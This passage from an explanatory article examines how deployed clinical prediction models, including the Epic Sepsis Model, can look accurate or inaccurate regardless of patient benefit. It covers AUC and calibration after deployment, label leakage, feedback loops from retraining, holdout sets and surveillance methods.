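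Chen and Oberst also simulated two updated models to show that the more accurate one isn't always better. The first alerted doctors to the sickest patients, whom an alert helped very little, and to one other group. The second missed the sickest patients but flagged three groups whom an alert helped a great deal. The simulation's figures imply that 48% of patients survived with the first model, which was right about 62.5% of them, and 71% survived with the second, which was right about 47.5%. Chen and Oberst recommend including several models in the original trial, so that later versions are more likely to resemble one already tested on patients.

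## Does accuracy after deployment show whether patients benefit?

Trials are slow and expensive, so after deploying a model, a hospital will often just keep measuring its accuracy and take a steady AUC as a sign that nothing is wrong. The European Medicines Agency recommends planned monitoring of AI used in the life cycle of medicines, but only of its predictive performance, according to van Amsterdam and colleagues. In an April 2025 paper in *Patterns*, they worked out when that kind of monitoring gives the wrong answer about whether patients benefit.

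### One yes/no feature and two policies

The setting is deliberately simple. Each patient has one yes/no feature, such as a fast-growing tumour, so a model can make only two different predictions. Before deploying the model, the hospital treats either everyone or no one. Afterwards, it uses a threshold to treat only the group with the higher predicted probability of the outcome, so treatment changes for exactly one group. The share of patients with the feature stays the same.

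By their definition, a model is harmful if either group has worse outcomes under the new policy than under the old one. Nothing changes for the other group, so harm to one group also makes outcomes worse on average. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC is at least as high after deployment as before. This definition compares AUCs calculated from patient records and does not measure what the prediction caused. The AUC need not be high, so a model whose AUC rose from 0.55 to 0.58 would count as self-fulfilling.

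### A higher AUC and 100 more deaths

In one radiotherapy example, a cancer centre wants to spare some dying patients the side effects, so it reserves treatment for those with the best predicted chance of surviving six months. Suppose the centre has 500 patients with slow-growing tumours and 500 with fast-growing ones, and has always treated all of them. Radiotherapy doesn't improve survival in the slow group, but without it the fast group's survival falls from 50% to 30%. The centre now treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 60%.

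| Tumour | Patients | Predicted survival | Survivors before the model | Survivors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 500 | 70% | 350 | 350 |
| Fast-growing | 500 | 50% | 250 | 150 |
| All | 1,000 | 60% | 600 | 500 |

Deaths rise from 400 to 500. With only two possible predictions, the AUC is the average of sensitivity (the share of survivors who had the higher prediction) and specificity (the share of patients who died who had the lower one).

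- **Before the model**, sensitivity is 350 / 600 = 58.3% and specificity is 250 / 400 = 62.5%, so the AUC is about 0.60.
- **After the model**, both are 350 / 500 = 70%, so the AUC is 0.70.

Anyone looking only at the AUC would conclude that the model had improved. The centre could have done better by treating only the fast-growing tumours. In that case, 600 patients would still have survived, 500 would have avoided the side effects, and the AUC would have stayed at 0.60, lower than under the harmful policy.

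### The eight cases

The AUC rises here because the group with the worse outlook does even worse. Its members make up a smaller share of the survivors, which raises sensitivity, and a larger share of the deaths, which raises specificity. The AUC also rises if the group with the better outlook does even better, and it falls if the gap between the groups narrows. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove this in the appendix to the preprint. So the AUC cannot fall after deployment if a treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely in both groups, and it must fall if the treatment makes the outcome less likely in both.

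Whether patients are harmed depends instead on whether the policy takes away a treatment that helped or introduces one that hurts. Combining the two results gives eight cases.

| Who gets treatment under the model | Earlier policy | AUC after deployment | What happened | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Treat everyone | Higher | Poor-outlook group lost a helpful treatment | Harmful |
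| Patients with a good outlook | Treat everyone | Lower | Poor-outlook group lost a damaging treatment | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good outlook | Treat no one | Higher | Good-outlook group gained a helpful treatment | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good outlook | Treat no one | Lower | Good-outlook group gained a damaging treatment | Harmful |
| High-risk patients | Treat everyone | Higher | Low-risk group lost a damaging treatment | Beneficial |
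| High-risk patients | Treat everyone | Lower | Low-risk group lost a helpful treatment | Harmful |
| High-risk patients | Treat no one | Higher | High-risk group gained a damaging treatment | Harmful |
| High-risk patients | Treat no one | Lower | High-risk group gained a helpful treatment | Beneficial |

When AUC rises, patients are harmed in two cases and benefit in two, and the same is true when it falls. The change in AUC therefore can't show whether patients benefit unless we also know who gets the treatment and what the hospital did before. The top row is the radiotherapy example, and the bottom row is the invented hospital whose alert saved 40 lives while its AUC fell from 0.77 to 0.66.

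Neither result depends on the AUC before deployment, so a model that does very well in external validation is as exposed to this problem as one that does poorly.

The cases are not equally likely, because doctors rarely use treatments that hurt everyone. With a treatment that helps, harm coincides with a rising AUC when doctors reserve the treatment for patients with a good outlook. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point to a real example, the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which exists partly to keep doctors from overtreating patients who are expected to do badly. Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist at the University of Edinburgh, gave a more everyday example in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms*, a collection of comments for journalists. A hospital short of physiotherapists might reserve intensive rehabilitation after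 knee replacement for patients with a good predicted recovery. The others would get fewer sessions and recover more slowly, so the prediction would look right.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also checked whether the effect is large enough to matter. They calculated the AUC before and after deployment for many combinations of treatment effect and patient group, using

log-odds(outcome) = β0 + βx·x + βt·t + βxt·x·t

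where x is the feature, t is the treatment, and βxt lets the treatment work better or worse in one group. They kept only combinations in which the treatment helps on average, as approved treatments usually do. In some of the harmful cases the AUC still rose by more than 0.1. These cases did not need extreme treatment effects or large differences in effect between the groups. The calculations used no patient data, so they show that the problem can arise at ordinary effect sizes but not how often it does.

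Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the eight cases for working out afterwards whether a model did harm when a hospital deployed it without a proper test, not for evaluating new models. Even for that purpose, the AUC is an indirect measure. If a hospital has outcomes from before and after deployment, and its mix of patients hasn't changed, it can directly compare survival in the group whose treatment changed.

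### Why a model that stays calibrated changed nothing

Deployment affects calibration differently from the AUC. In the radiotherapy example, the model was well calibrated before deployment, but afterwards it predicted 50% survival for a group in which 30% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated model must lose its calibration whenever using it to decide which groups get treatment changes the outcome it predicts.

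1. The new policy treats one group and not the other, so the two predictions lie on opposite sides of the threshold. They must be different numbers, which means that calibration has to hold in each group separately.
2. If the model was calibrated before deployment, f(x) equals the outcome rate in group x under the old policy.
3. If it is still calibrated afterwards, f(x) also equals the outcome rate in group x under the new policy. So the two outcome rates are the same.
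4. The difference between those rates is [πf(x) − π0(x)] × [P(Y1 = 1 | x) − P(Y0 = 1 | x)], which is the change in treatment multiplied by the effect of treatment.
5. A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero. Either the group's treatment did not change, or the treatment has no effect on the outcome in that group.

A model calibrated both before and after deployment can still be useful for treatment decisions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that it is not, but their proof covers only the outcome that the model predicts. Suppose radiotherapy had no effect on survival in the fast-growing group either. Withholding it would leave survival at 50% and the model perfectly calibrated, but 500 patients would avoid the side effects, which was the centre's original aim. Doctors who use the Manchester score hope for the same result.

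The proof also depends on having only two groups. Real models often give the same prediction to patients who respond differently to treatment. If everyone in a group has a predicted risk of 40%, and treatment cuts the risk to 20% for half of them and raises it to 60% for the rest, the group's average is still 40%. The model stays calibrated even though the policy has helped some patients and harmed others. So lasting calibration in a real hospital shows that the policy did not change the average risk among patients with the same prediction, provided that nothing else changed.

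### Reading the direction of the error

If the model was well calibrated before deployment and the patient mix is stable, outcomes worse than predicted in the group whose treatment changed suggest harm, and better outcomes suggest benefit. Survival in the fast-growing group was 20 percentage points below the prediction after the centre withdrew treatment, which among 500 patients gives the 100 extra deaths. In the invented hospital with the alert, 20% of flagged patients died instead of the predicted 40%, which among 200 patients gives the 40 lives saved.

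This reading fails if something else changes at the same time. Suppose better supportive care raises the survival of patients with fast-growing tumours by 20 points, with or without radiotherapy. Untreated patients in this group now survive 50% of the time, as the model predicts, and treated ones would survive 70% of the time. The AUC is still 0.60 and the calibration is perfect, but withholding radiotherapy still causes 100 deaths. The same reading can also make an ineffective treatment look beneficial. If the hospital using the alert begins admitting patients earlier in their illness, deaths among flagged patients might fall from 40% to 20% even though the treatment prompted by the alert has no effect.

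Hospitals can partly guard against this by checking patients whose treatment the model did not change. In the alert hospital, the death rate among the 800 unflagged patients should stay at 5%. If that rate changes too, something other than the alert is probably affecting deaths. But this check would miss a change that affects only very sick patients.

Patient mix does change in practice, and this affects accuracy as well as outcomes. Much of the evidence concerns the Epic Sepsis Model, which comes with Epic Systems' widely used records software. It warns of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that alerts from the model rose sharply when the pandemic began, even though cancelled planned operations had reduced the number of patients. Michigan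 Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports a comparison of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

A newer version shows the same pattern within one group of hospitals. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) measured how well this version predicted sepsis within the next eight hours. The AUC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everyone is at high risk and ranking patients by risk is harder. A hospital that added intensive care beds could therefore see its overall AUC fall even if no patient were worse off.

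### What the proofs leave out

Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave several extensions to later work: features with more than two values, policies without a threshold, and earlier policies that varied between patients or were partly random. They also note that a policy could harm a subgroup defined by a characteristic the model doesn't use.

Of the assumptions, a uniform earlier policy is the one real hospitals are least likely to meet. Suppose 1,000 high-risk and 1,000 low-risk patients have untreated death risks of 40% and 10%, a treatment halves both risks, and doctors have been treating half of each group. Then 300 high-risk and 75 low-risk patients die. With the model, doctors treat all the high-risk patients and none of the others, and 200 high-risk and 100 low-risk patients die. The AUC falls from 0.68 to 0.60. The new policy saves 75 lives overall, but 25 more low-risk patients die.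 Harm to one group therefore no longer implies harm on average, and none of the eight cases applies.

Ian Simpson, a professor of biomedical informatics at Edinburgh, told the Science Media Centre that models of this kind are not yet widely used in the National Health Service. He added that the problem is less acute for the diagnostic tools that are widely used there, because doctors usually decide on treatment through existing procedures after the diagnosis. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist at the University of Hertfordshire, argued that human oversight is necessary. In the radiotherapy example, the predictions would look correct, so oversight would help only if a doctor knew that fast-growing tumours respond well and was willing to depart from the protocol.

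### The Epic Sepsis Model's low score

The best-known poor result for a deployed model comes from *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan, 2021). It examined 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which (7%) involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, far below the figures from its developer, Epic. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It caught only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong. However, Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise about when it began.

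Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that the 2021 researchers had removed the stays in which an alert could have appeared. This result therefore does not fit well with the explanation van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest, which is that successful alerts can lower a model's AUC.

Doctors might still have prevented sepsis in high-scoring patients on their own judgement, and the published counts allow a rough check. The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. For its true sensitivity to have been 60%, doctors would have had to prevent about 1,720 cases among flagged patients, because (843 + 1,720) / (2,552 + 1,720) = 60%. That would be two-thirds of the sepsis that would otherwise have occurred in that group, and 28% of the apparent false alarms would have been prevented cases. Doctors probably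 prevented some cases, but not that many. Most of the low sensitivity looks like a real weakness of the model.

### Accuracy that comes from doctors' suspicions

Clinicians' actions can also make a model look better than it is. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics. The first Epic model used antibiotics as an input, so the order raised the score. If the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis an hour later, the high score counted as a correct early warning, although the doctor had already acted. Researchers call this label leakage.

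Kamran and colleagues measured its effect in 77,582 stays at the same hospital between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, the first of these orders, or an order for intravenous fluids, came before the patient met the criteria. The researchers took the highest score in each stay up to each of three cut-off times. For comparison, they built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not doctors' orders.

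| Scores counted | Epic AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged stays that had sepsis | Simple model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% | Not reported |
| Only before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% | 0.60 |
| Only before the first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% | 0.51 |

Before doctors had acted, the Epic model did no better than chance. Kamran and colleagues had asked whether it was adding to doctors' knowledge or "looking over the shoulders of clinicians", and these figures suggest the latter. In *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, Donna Tjandra, one of the researchers, told Smith that testing a model on data from after doctors suspect sepsis can make it look strong without showing that it would help them.

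Leakage accounts for only part of the drop. Less information of any kind is available earlier in a stay. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 orders on record at the first sign of treatment, against 79 when they met the criteria. The simple model did not use those orders, but its AUC still fell by 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's. This roughly suggests that more than half of Epic's drop comes from having less data.

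The cut-off at the first order may also be too strict. Doctors give antibiotics and fluids for many reasons, and a quarter of the antibiotic orders came more than 11 hours before the patient met the sepsis criteria. Some of these patients were probably being treated for something else, and a later sepsis warning could still have been useful to their doctors.

The time at which a patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis is a poor marker of when a warning would help. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge* reports a study in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a standard definition on which many models are trained. By that measure, a model that warns four hours before a patient meets Sepsis-3 would warn three hours after clinicians would have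 started antibiotics.

### Does the new version do better?

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it in live use on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, which ran silently on the same patients. When they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the new version's AUC was 0.80 to 0.90. Its correct warnings came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the health system. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

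Live use can inflate accuracy in a new way. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having sepsis only if staff order a culture and antibiotics around the time that a score for organ function worsens. Suppose an alert prompts doctors to order both for 20 patients whose organs are failing because of heart disease. The 20 alerts then count as correct predictions of sepsis, though they would have been false alarms if nobody had seen them. The old version runs silently, so its alerts can't prompt these orders, and the comparison favours the new version.

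Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have inflated the accuracy in this way, but they point out that the rate of sepsis did not change after the switch and that staff were already used to alerts from the old version. The steady rate is reassuring but not conclusive, because it would also stay the same if alerts created some recorded cases and prevented as many others. A silent test of both versions would have been better, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

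Dutta and colleagues ran the new version silently on 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals in Massachusetts General's health system, and its AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89. No alert could have influenced those records, so most of the accuracy that Wong and colleagues found in live use is probably real.

It is less certain whether the model stays accurate without the information in doctors' suspicions. Dutta and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy when they counted only scores from before doctors had recognised sepsis. For Sepsis-3, this is a weak test of the influence of culture and antibiotic orders, because the study had already defined onset as the first order for either. When they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUC fell to 0.75. Another measure, which rises when more of the patients have sepsis, went up from 0.24 to 0.38. The lactate analysis therefore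 probably covered a sicker group, which would explain part of the fall in AUC. Neither this study nor the live one tested whether patients did better with the model.

How researchers count predictions can change measured accuracy as much as anything doctors do. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the new version in three Boston-area hospitals, without local adjustment and without showing doctors the scores. They first scored each of 31,951 stays by its highest prediction, taken from the eight hours before sepsis or, for patients without sepsis, from the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. Using the same model and patients, they then checked hour by hour whether the latest predictions were followed by sepsis within eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, with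 24 false alerts for every true one. When they also simulated muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do to avoid overwhelming staff, the AUC fell to 0.53.

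## What happens when a model is retrained on outcomes it changed?

When a deployed model's accuracy falls, hospitals often retrain it on recent records. But those records include patients whom doctors treated because of the model's predictions, so the effects of each version become part of the data for the next. The proofs by van Amsterdam and colleagues cover only a single deployment without retraining.

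### An alert that switches itself off

Suppose the 200 high-risk patients in the invented hospital are those with high blood lactate. Without treatment, 40% of them die, compared with 5% of the other 800 patients. Treatment halves the risk of death. The hospital treats anyone with a predicted risk above 30% and refits the model every year to the previous year's records.

1. The first model, fitted to records from before the alert, gives patients with high lactate a 40% risk. Doctors treat all 200, and 40 die instead of 80.
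2. The hospital refits the model to these records. High lactate now seems much less dangerous. It multiplied the odds of death by 12.7 in the old records and multiplies them by only 4.75 in the new ones.
3. The updated model gives the same kind of patient a 20% risk. No alert appears, doctors don't give the treatment, and 80 die.
4. The next update uses the records of these untreated patients, so the predicted risk returns to 40% and the alerts start again.

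| Year | Predicted risk with high lactate | Alert | Deaths among the 200 | All deaths | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | On | 40 | 80 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 20% | Off | 80 | 120 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 40% | On | 40 | 80 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 20% | Off | 80 | 120 | 0.77 |

The model is miscalibrated every year, so there is always a reason to retrain it. The AUC rises after the first update, so the update looks like a success even though 40 more patients die that year. Fitting the model to all past records doesn't help. The records from before the alert and from year 1 together give a risk of 30%, which is not above the threshold, so the alert still switches off in year 2. The deaths in year 2 raise the estimate to 33%, and the alert returns. The example assumes that doctors stop treating these patients as soon as the alert stops. If they have learned to recognise such patients, the harm will come later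 or not at all.

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argued in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that the better a model and the treatments it prompts work, the faster the model seems to degrade, and that refitting is not always the best response. They wanted developers to model the outcome and the treatments together. In a reply the same year, *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims*, Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues agreed about the problem but argued that adding treatments to a model is not enough. They thought such a model should predict untreated risk, which takes explicit causal methods to estimate.

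### When the predictions settle down

Doctors don't always follow a strict threshold. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analyse a more gradual response, assuming that each update fits its data perfectly. Let ρ be a patient's predicted risk and h(ρ) the risk that results when doctors act on it. A higher prediction leads to more treatment and so to a lower resulting risk, which means that exactly one prediction equals the risk it produces. If the slope of h at that point is −1 or below, the predictions from successive versions end up alternating between two values. If doctors respond weakly enough, the predictions converge.

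For example, if doctors treat a share of the high-lactate patients equal to the predicted risk, then h(ρ) = 0.4 − 0.2ρ, and successive versions of the model predict 40%, 32%, 33.6% and so on, settling at 33.3%. At that point the model is perfectly calibrated and further retraining doesn't change it. But doctors treat only a third of these patients, so about 67 of the 200 die each year, compared with 40 if all were treated. If doctors instead treat nobody at a predicted risk of 25% or less and everybody at 35% or more, with the share rising evenly in between, h has a slope of −2 in that range and the predictions alternate between 40% and 20%, as before.

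Liley and colleagues also show that retraining can make a better statistical method look worse. In their simulation, the outcome depends on two characteristics, one of which doctors can change. A crude model that sorts patients into two groups had an average error of 0.124 before anyone acted on it. Logistic regression would have had an error of 0.056 on the same kind of data, but when they fitted it to data collected while doctors were acting on the crude model, its error was 0.197. A hospital might reasonably but wrongly conclude that it should keep the crude model.

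They accept ordinary retraining when a score doesn't affect care, for example when surgeons use it only to tell patients what to expect. Otherwise they advise against it, and call the FDA's 2019 proposal to let manufacturers update models under performance monitoring "potentially seriously flawed".

### False alarms that come true

In the example, treatment saved patients and the model learned to underestimate their risk. The opposite can happen if a prediction of death leads doctors to stop treatment. Suppose 100 of 1,000 intensive care patients would die with full treatment. A model predicts death for 150 patients, including 60 of the 100. If doctors move all 150 to palliative care and all of them die, there will be 190 deaths, 90 of them caused by the model's mistakes. Every prediction of death will look correct, and the next version of the model will learn from those 90 deaths.

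Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this kind of retraining with intensive care records from a Boston hospital. When clinicians fully trusted the model, the false positive rate (the share of survivors the model had predicted would die) rose with each update.

Adam, Chang and colleagues tested ways to slow the process in a follow-up paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022). They used 31,000 records and a model that predicts death within 48 hours, which they updated every year and tested on the next year's patients. The threshold that initially best balanced missed deaths and false alarms had a false positive rate of 19%, but a stricter threshold, with a rate of 9%, gave a better model in the long run. When there were many false alarms, simpler models also lasted longer than complex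 ones, because complex models fitted the deaths that followed false alarms more closely. Most of these results assume the worst case, in which every patient wrongly expected to die does die. The model deteriorated more slowly when the researchers assumed that only some of these patients died.

### Retraining in simulated intensive care

*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest simulation, which used the records of 130,000 intensive care admissions at two hospital systems, in New York and Boston. To test retraining, the researchers divided the records into ten periods, trained a model on one period to predict death, and simulated its use in the next by changing some recorded deaths to survivals. They then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process. The "effective intervention rate"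 is the share of correct warnings that lead doctors to prevent the death.

Even at a rate of 5%, a single retraining lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. Specificity (the share of survivors correctly left unflagged) fell from 44% to 27%, with the threshold set to catch 90% of deaths. Averaged over all the updates, specificity was 60% when the model had no effect on patients, 48% at a rate of 5%, and 41% at 50%. The retrained models tended to underestimate risk. The version published in 2023 reported a 9 to 39 percent loss of specificity after retraining, according to HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023).

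These losses are surprisingly large for a model that prevents one death in 20, and another assumption may explain part of them. To represent neglect, Vaid and colleagues also changed 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly left unflagged from survivors to deaths. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die and the model flags 90 of them. Preventing 5% of those 90 deaths saves four or five patients. At a specificity of 44%, the model leaves 396 survivors unflagged, and about four of them die of neglect. The simulation therefore adds nearly as many deaths as it prevents, and the added deaths are among patients who looked safe. This would also explain why preventing 5% of deaths lowered average specificity by 12 points, while preventing ten times as many lowered it by only seven more.

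Using one model can also distort the data used to train another. In a second simulation, Vaid and colleagues developed a model to predict death after hospitals had begun using one that predicts kidney injury. Of the 1,074 deaths in the death model's training data, 404 followed a kidney injury. When use of the kidney model prevented half the injuries it correctly predicted, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the records. The death model's AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but its specificity fell from 63% to 54%.

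The last simulation ran several models at once, with doctors acting on predictions in random order. Each action changed the patient's condition, which made the other models' predictions outdated. The more often doctors followed the models, the more random the results became. Akhil Vaid, the lead researcher, called this a "model-eat-model world" in *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, an article from IHPI, a health research institute at the University of Michigan.

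### Little evidence from live systems

A simulation needs a figure for how often alerts prevent the outcome, and few hospitals have measured it. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) reported a measurement for CHARTwatch in a conference poster, *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*. CHARTwatch has predicted deterioration among patients on medical wards at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. The researchers surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34, and they were more likely to act when they agreed.

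Colacci and colleagues judged that an effective intervention rate of 10% best matched what they saw. When they simulated retraining at that rate, each update changed the AUC by less than 2%, though the changes added up over time. This effect is much milder than the one Vaid and colleagues found at a 5% rate. In the invented hospital, a 10% rate would lower the death rate of high-lactate patients only from 40% to 36%, so they would still trigger the alert. Patients just above the threshold would lose the alert first, because a risk of 32% would appear as 29%.

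The poster used live data for the intervention rate but still simulated the retraining. None of the studies discussed here followed a hospital that retrained a live model and compared patient outcomes before and after.

### Holding some patients out

The better an alert works, the less its records show about what would happen without it. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this trade-off. It derives upper limits on how badly a model trained on a sample can do in the wider population when predictions change outcomes in the sample, the population or both. The limits depend partly on the share of the sample that responded to the predictions. In the paper's example, which uses German employment records, a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment can get a person into job training, and the limit rises as the predictions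 send more people to training. The paper also proves that retraining on data the predictions have already changed can lower the limits. But the theory assumes that small changes to a model have small effects on the data, which isn't true of the alert in the invented hospital. It also covers only the model's errors, not how well people do.

A holdout set deals with the trade-off by giving up some of the benefit. The hospital chooses some patients at random, doesn't calculate their risk scores, and fits the next version only to them. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, worked out how many patients to choose. The total cost of holding out n of N patients is

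ℓ(n) = k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

Here k₁ is the average harm per patient without a score, measured for example in deaths, and k₂(n) is the average harm per patient with a score fitted to n patients. A larger holdout set leaves more patients without the score but makes the next version more accurate for everyone else.

Suppose the invented hospital sets the new predicted risk to the death rate among the high-lactate patients in the holdout set. Each held-out patient has a 40% risk of death instead of 20%. If 30% or fewer of them happen to die, the alert switches off for everyone else the following year.

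| High-lactate patients held out | Extra deaths among them | Chance that the alert switches off | Expected extra deaths among the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 25% | 9.0 | 13.0 |
| 30 | 6 | 18% | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| 50 | 10 | 10% | 2.9 | 12.9 |
| 100 | 20 | 2% | 0.5 | 20.5 |

The best size in the table is 30, which leads to 12 extra deaths a year. Retraining on all patients leads to 40 every second year, or an average of 20 a year. Leaving the first model alone would lead to none, but only because the untreated risk in this example never changes. A hospital that wants to update its model usually suspects that the risk has changed.

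Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied their method to ASPRE, a score that helps doctors decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. They assumed a region with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new version of the score every five years, so N is 400,000. The best size for the holdout set was 10,271 women, about 2.6% of the total, with a 90% confidence interval of 8,103 to 12,438. A method with fewer assumptions gave 13,313 at almost the same cost. They recommend erring on the large side, because the cost rises faster when the set is too small.

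Under typical assumptions the best size for a holdout set grows only with the square root of N, so holdout sets suit national scores much better than a single hospital's alert. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also prove that in large populations a holdout set beats both never updating and retraining on everyone. Their proof assumes that the most accurate score always leads to the best outcomes, but the radiotherapy example shows that this assumption can be false. A hospital also can't use patients who triggered an alert but went untreated as a holdout set, because doctors had reasons for not treating them. The ethical objections to withholding scores remain for fast-moving illnesses such as sepsis.

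### Recording who was treated

A hospital that won't withhold scores can try to record which patients the predictions affected. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), Vaid and colleagues recommended in their study tracking how and when predictions influence decisions, because most remedies depend on this information. But even a complete record of treatments doesn't show how much a score influenced each decision.

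Vaid and colleagues tested two uses of such records. One dropped the patients for whom doctors had acted on a prediction, and the other added a variable that marks them. Neither fully restored accuracy after retraining. The corrections mostly recovered a measure of how well the model picks out deaths, but not the lost specificity. When the researchers developed the death model after the kidney model, the corrections helped somewhat at low intervention rates and made no noticeable difference at high ones.

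The invented hospital shows why dropping patients is risky. Doctors treated all 200 high-lactate patients, so dropping them would leave the next version with no information about high lactate. Colacci and colleagues tried removing only patients who had an alert but no bad outcome, since the alert might have prevented one, and found that this may reduce the bias. In the invented hospital, this would remove the 160 survivors and leave the 40 patients who died, so the next version would estimate a 100% risk for patients with high lactate. Its AUC might still be good, but its probabilities would be unusable.

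Using treatment as an input doesn't work either when everyone with high lactate is treated and nobody else is, because the model can't separate the harm of high lactate from the benefit of treatment. If doctors treat only some of the high-lactate patients, confounding by intervention distorts the comparison. The hospital would do better to use a trial result. If a trial has shown that the treatment halves the risk, the 20% death rate among treated patients implies an untreated risk of 40%, so the hospital keeps the alert on.

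### Monitoring a model that works

Hospitals also need to know when retraining is necessary, which means distinguishing a model that has become inaccurate from one that prevents the outcomes it predicts. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) note that researchers agree much less about what to measure in monitoring than in validation. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, argue that the obvious options all have drawbacks. Withholding scores from random patients gives a fair test but amounts to a permanent trial. Tracking deaths doesn't isolate the model's accuracy, because deaths also depend on whether doctors act on the alerts, what treatments they have and the season. Adding treatment as an input can make the errors worse because of confounding by intervention.

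Feng's group has adapted the CUSUM chart, a factory quality-control tool, to add up the gaps between predictions and outcomes and raise an alarm when the total passes a limit. Their version examines calibration among patients with the same recorded characteristics instead of across all patients at once. It works if treated and untreated patients with the same characteristics have the same underlying risk, or if any bias in who gets treated stays constant over time. But in their simulations it became less effective as clinicians trusted the model more, which Ansari and colleagues point out is when the distortion is greatest. A second procedure, which monitors how often the model is correct when it alerts and when it doesn't, applies only if the treatment was not in use before the model. Both procedures can detect a change but do not estimate its size.

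Ansari and colleagues propose calculating what the accuracy would have been without the model's influence. Let E be the model's effect on the overall death rate. They estimate it as the average effect of treatment on the patients treated after deployment, multiplied by the share treated, minus the same product from before deployment. The corrected share of alerts that are right is then

observed share − E / (share of patients with an alert)

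In the invented hospital with the effective treatment, nobody got the treatment before the alert and 20% of patients got it afterwards, which lowered their risk by 20 percentage points. So E = −0.20 × 0.20 − 0 = −0.04, and the corrected share is 0.20 + 0.04 / 0.20 = 40%, which is the true untreated risk. The same approach raises the measured sensitivity from 50% to 67%, which is also correct. In the other invented hospital, where the treatment was ineffective, E is 0 and the share stays at 20%. The two hospitals have identical records, so the method can distinguish them only because someone supplied the effect of the treatment. If either hospital wrongly believed that treatment lowers risk by 10 points, its corrected share would be 30%.

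In simulations, the observed share of correct alerts was off by about 65% when the model raised the treatment rate by 16 percentage points, while the corrected figure stayed close to the truth. Ansari and colleagues have not yet reported a test of the correction on a live model. The correction assumes that the model influences doctors only through its alerts and that the records contain everything needed to estimate the effect of treatment. It also allows only one prediction per patient, so it cannot be used with the Epic Sepsis Model or others that keep updating their estimates.

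## Can untreated risk be scored from routine records?

Ansari and colleagues correct a model's accuracy with an outside estimate of the treatment's effect. Another approach, called counterfactual evaluation, tries to score the model directly against the outcomes patients would have had under a stated treatment. For a model that guides the decision to treat, the stated treatment is usually none. Hospital records show outcomes without treatment only for the patients whom doctors left untreated, and those patients usually differ from the rest. Few developers have attempted counterfactual evaluation. Keogh and Van Geloven cite a review that found 13 studies of prediction under intervention, none of which had assessed how well the predictions performed.

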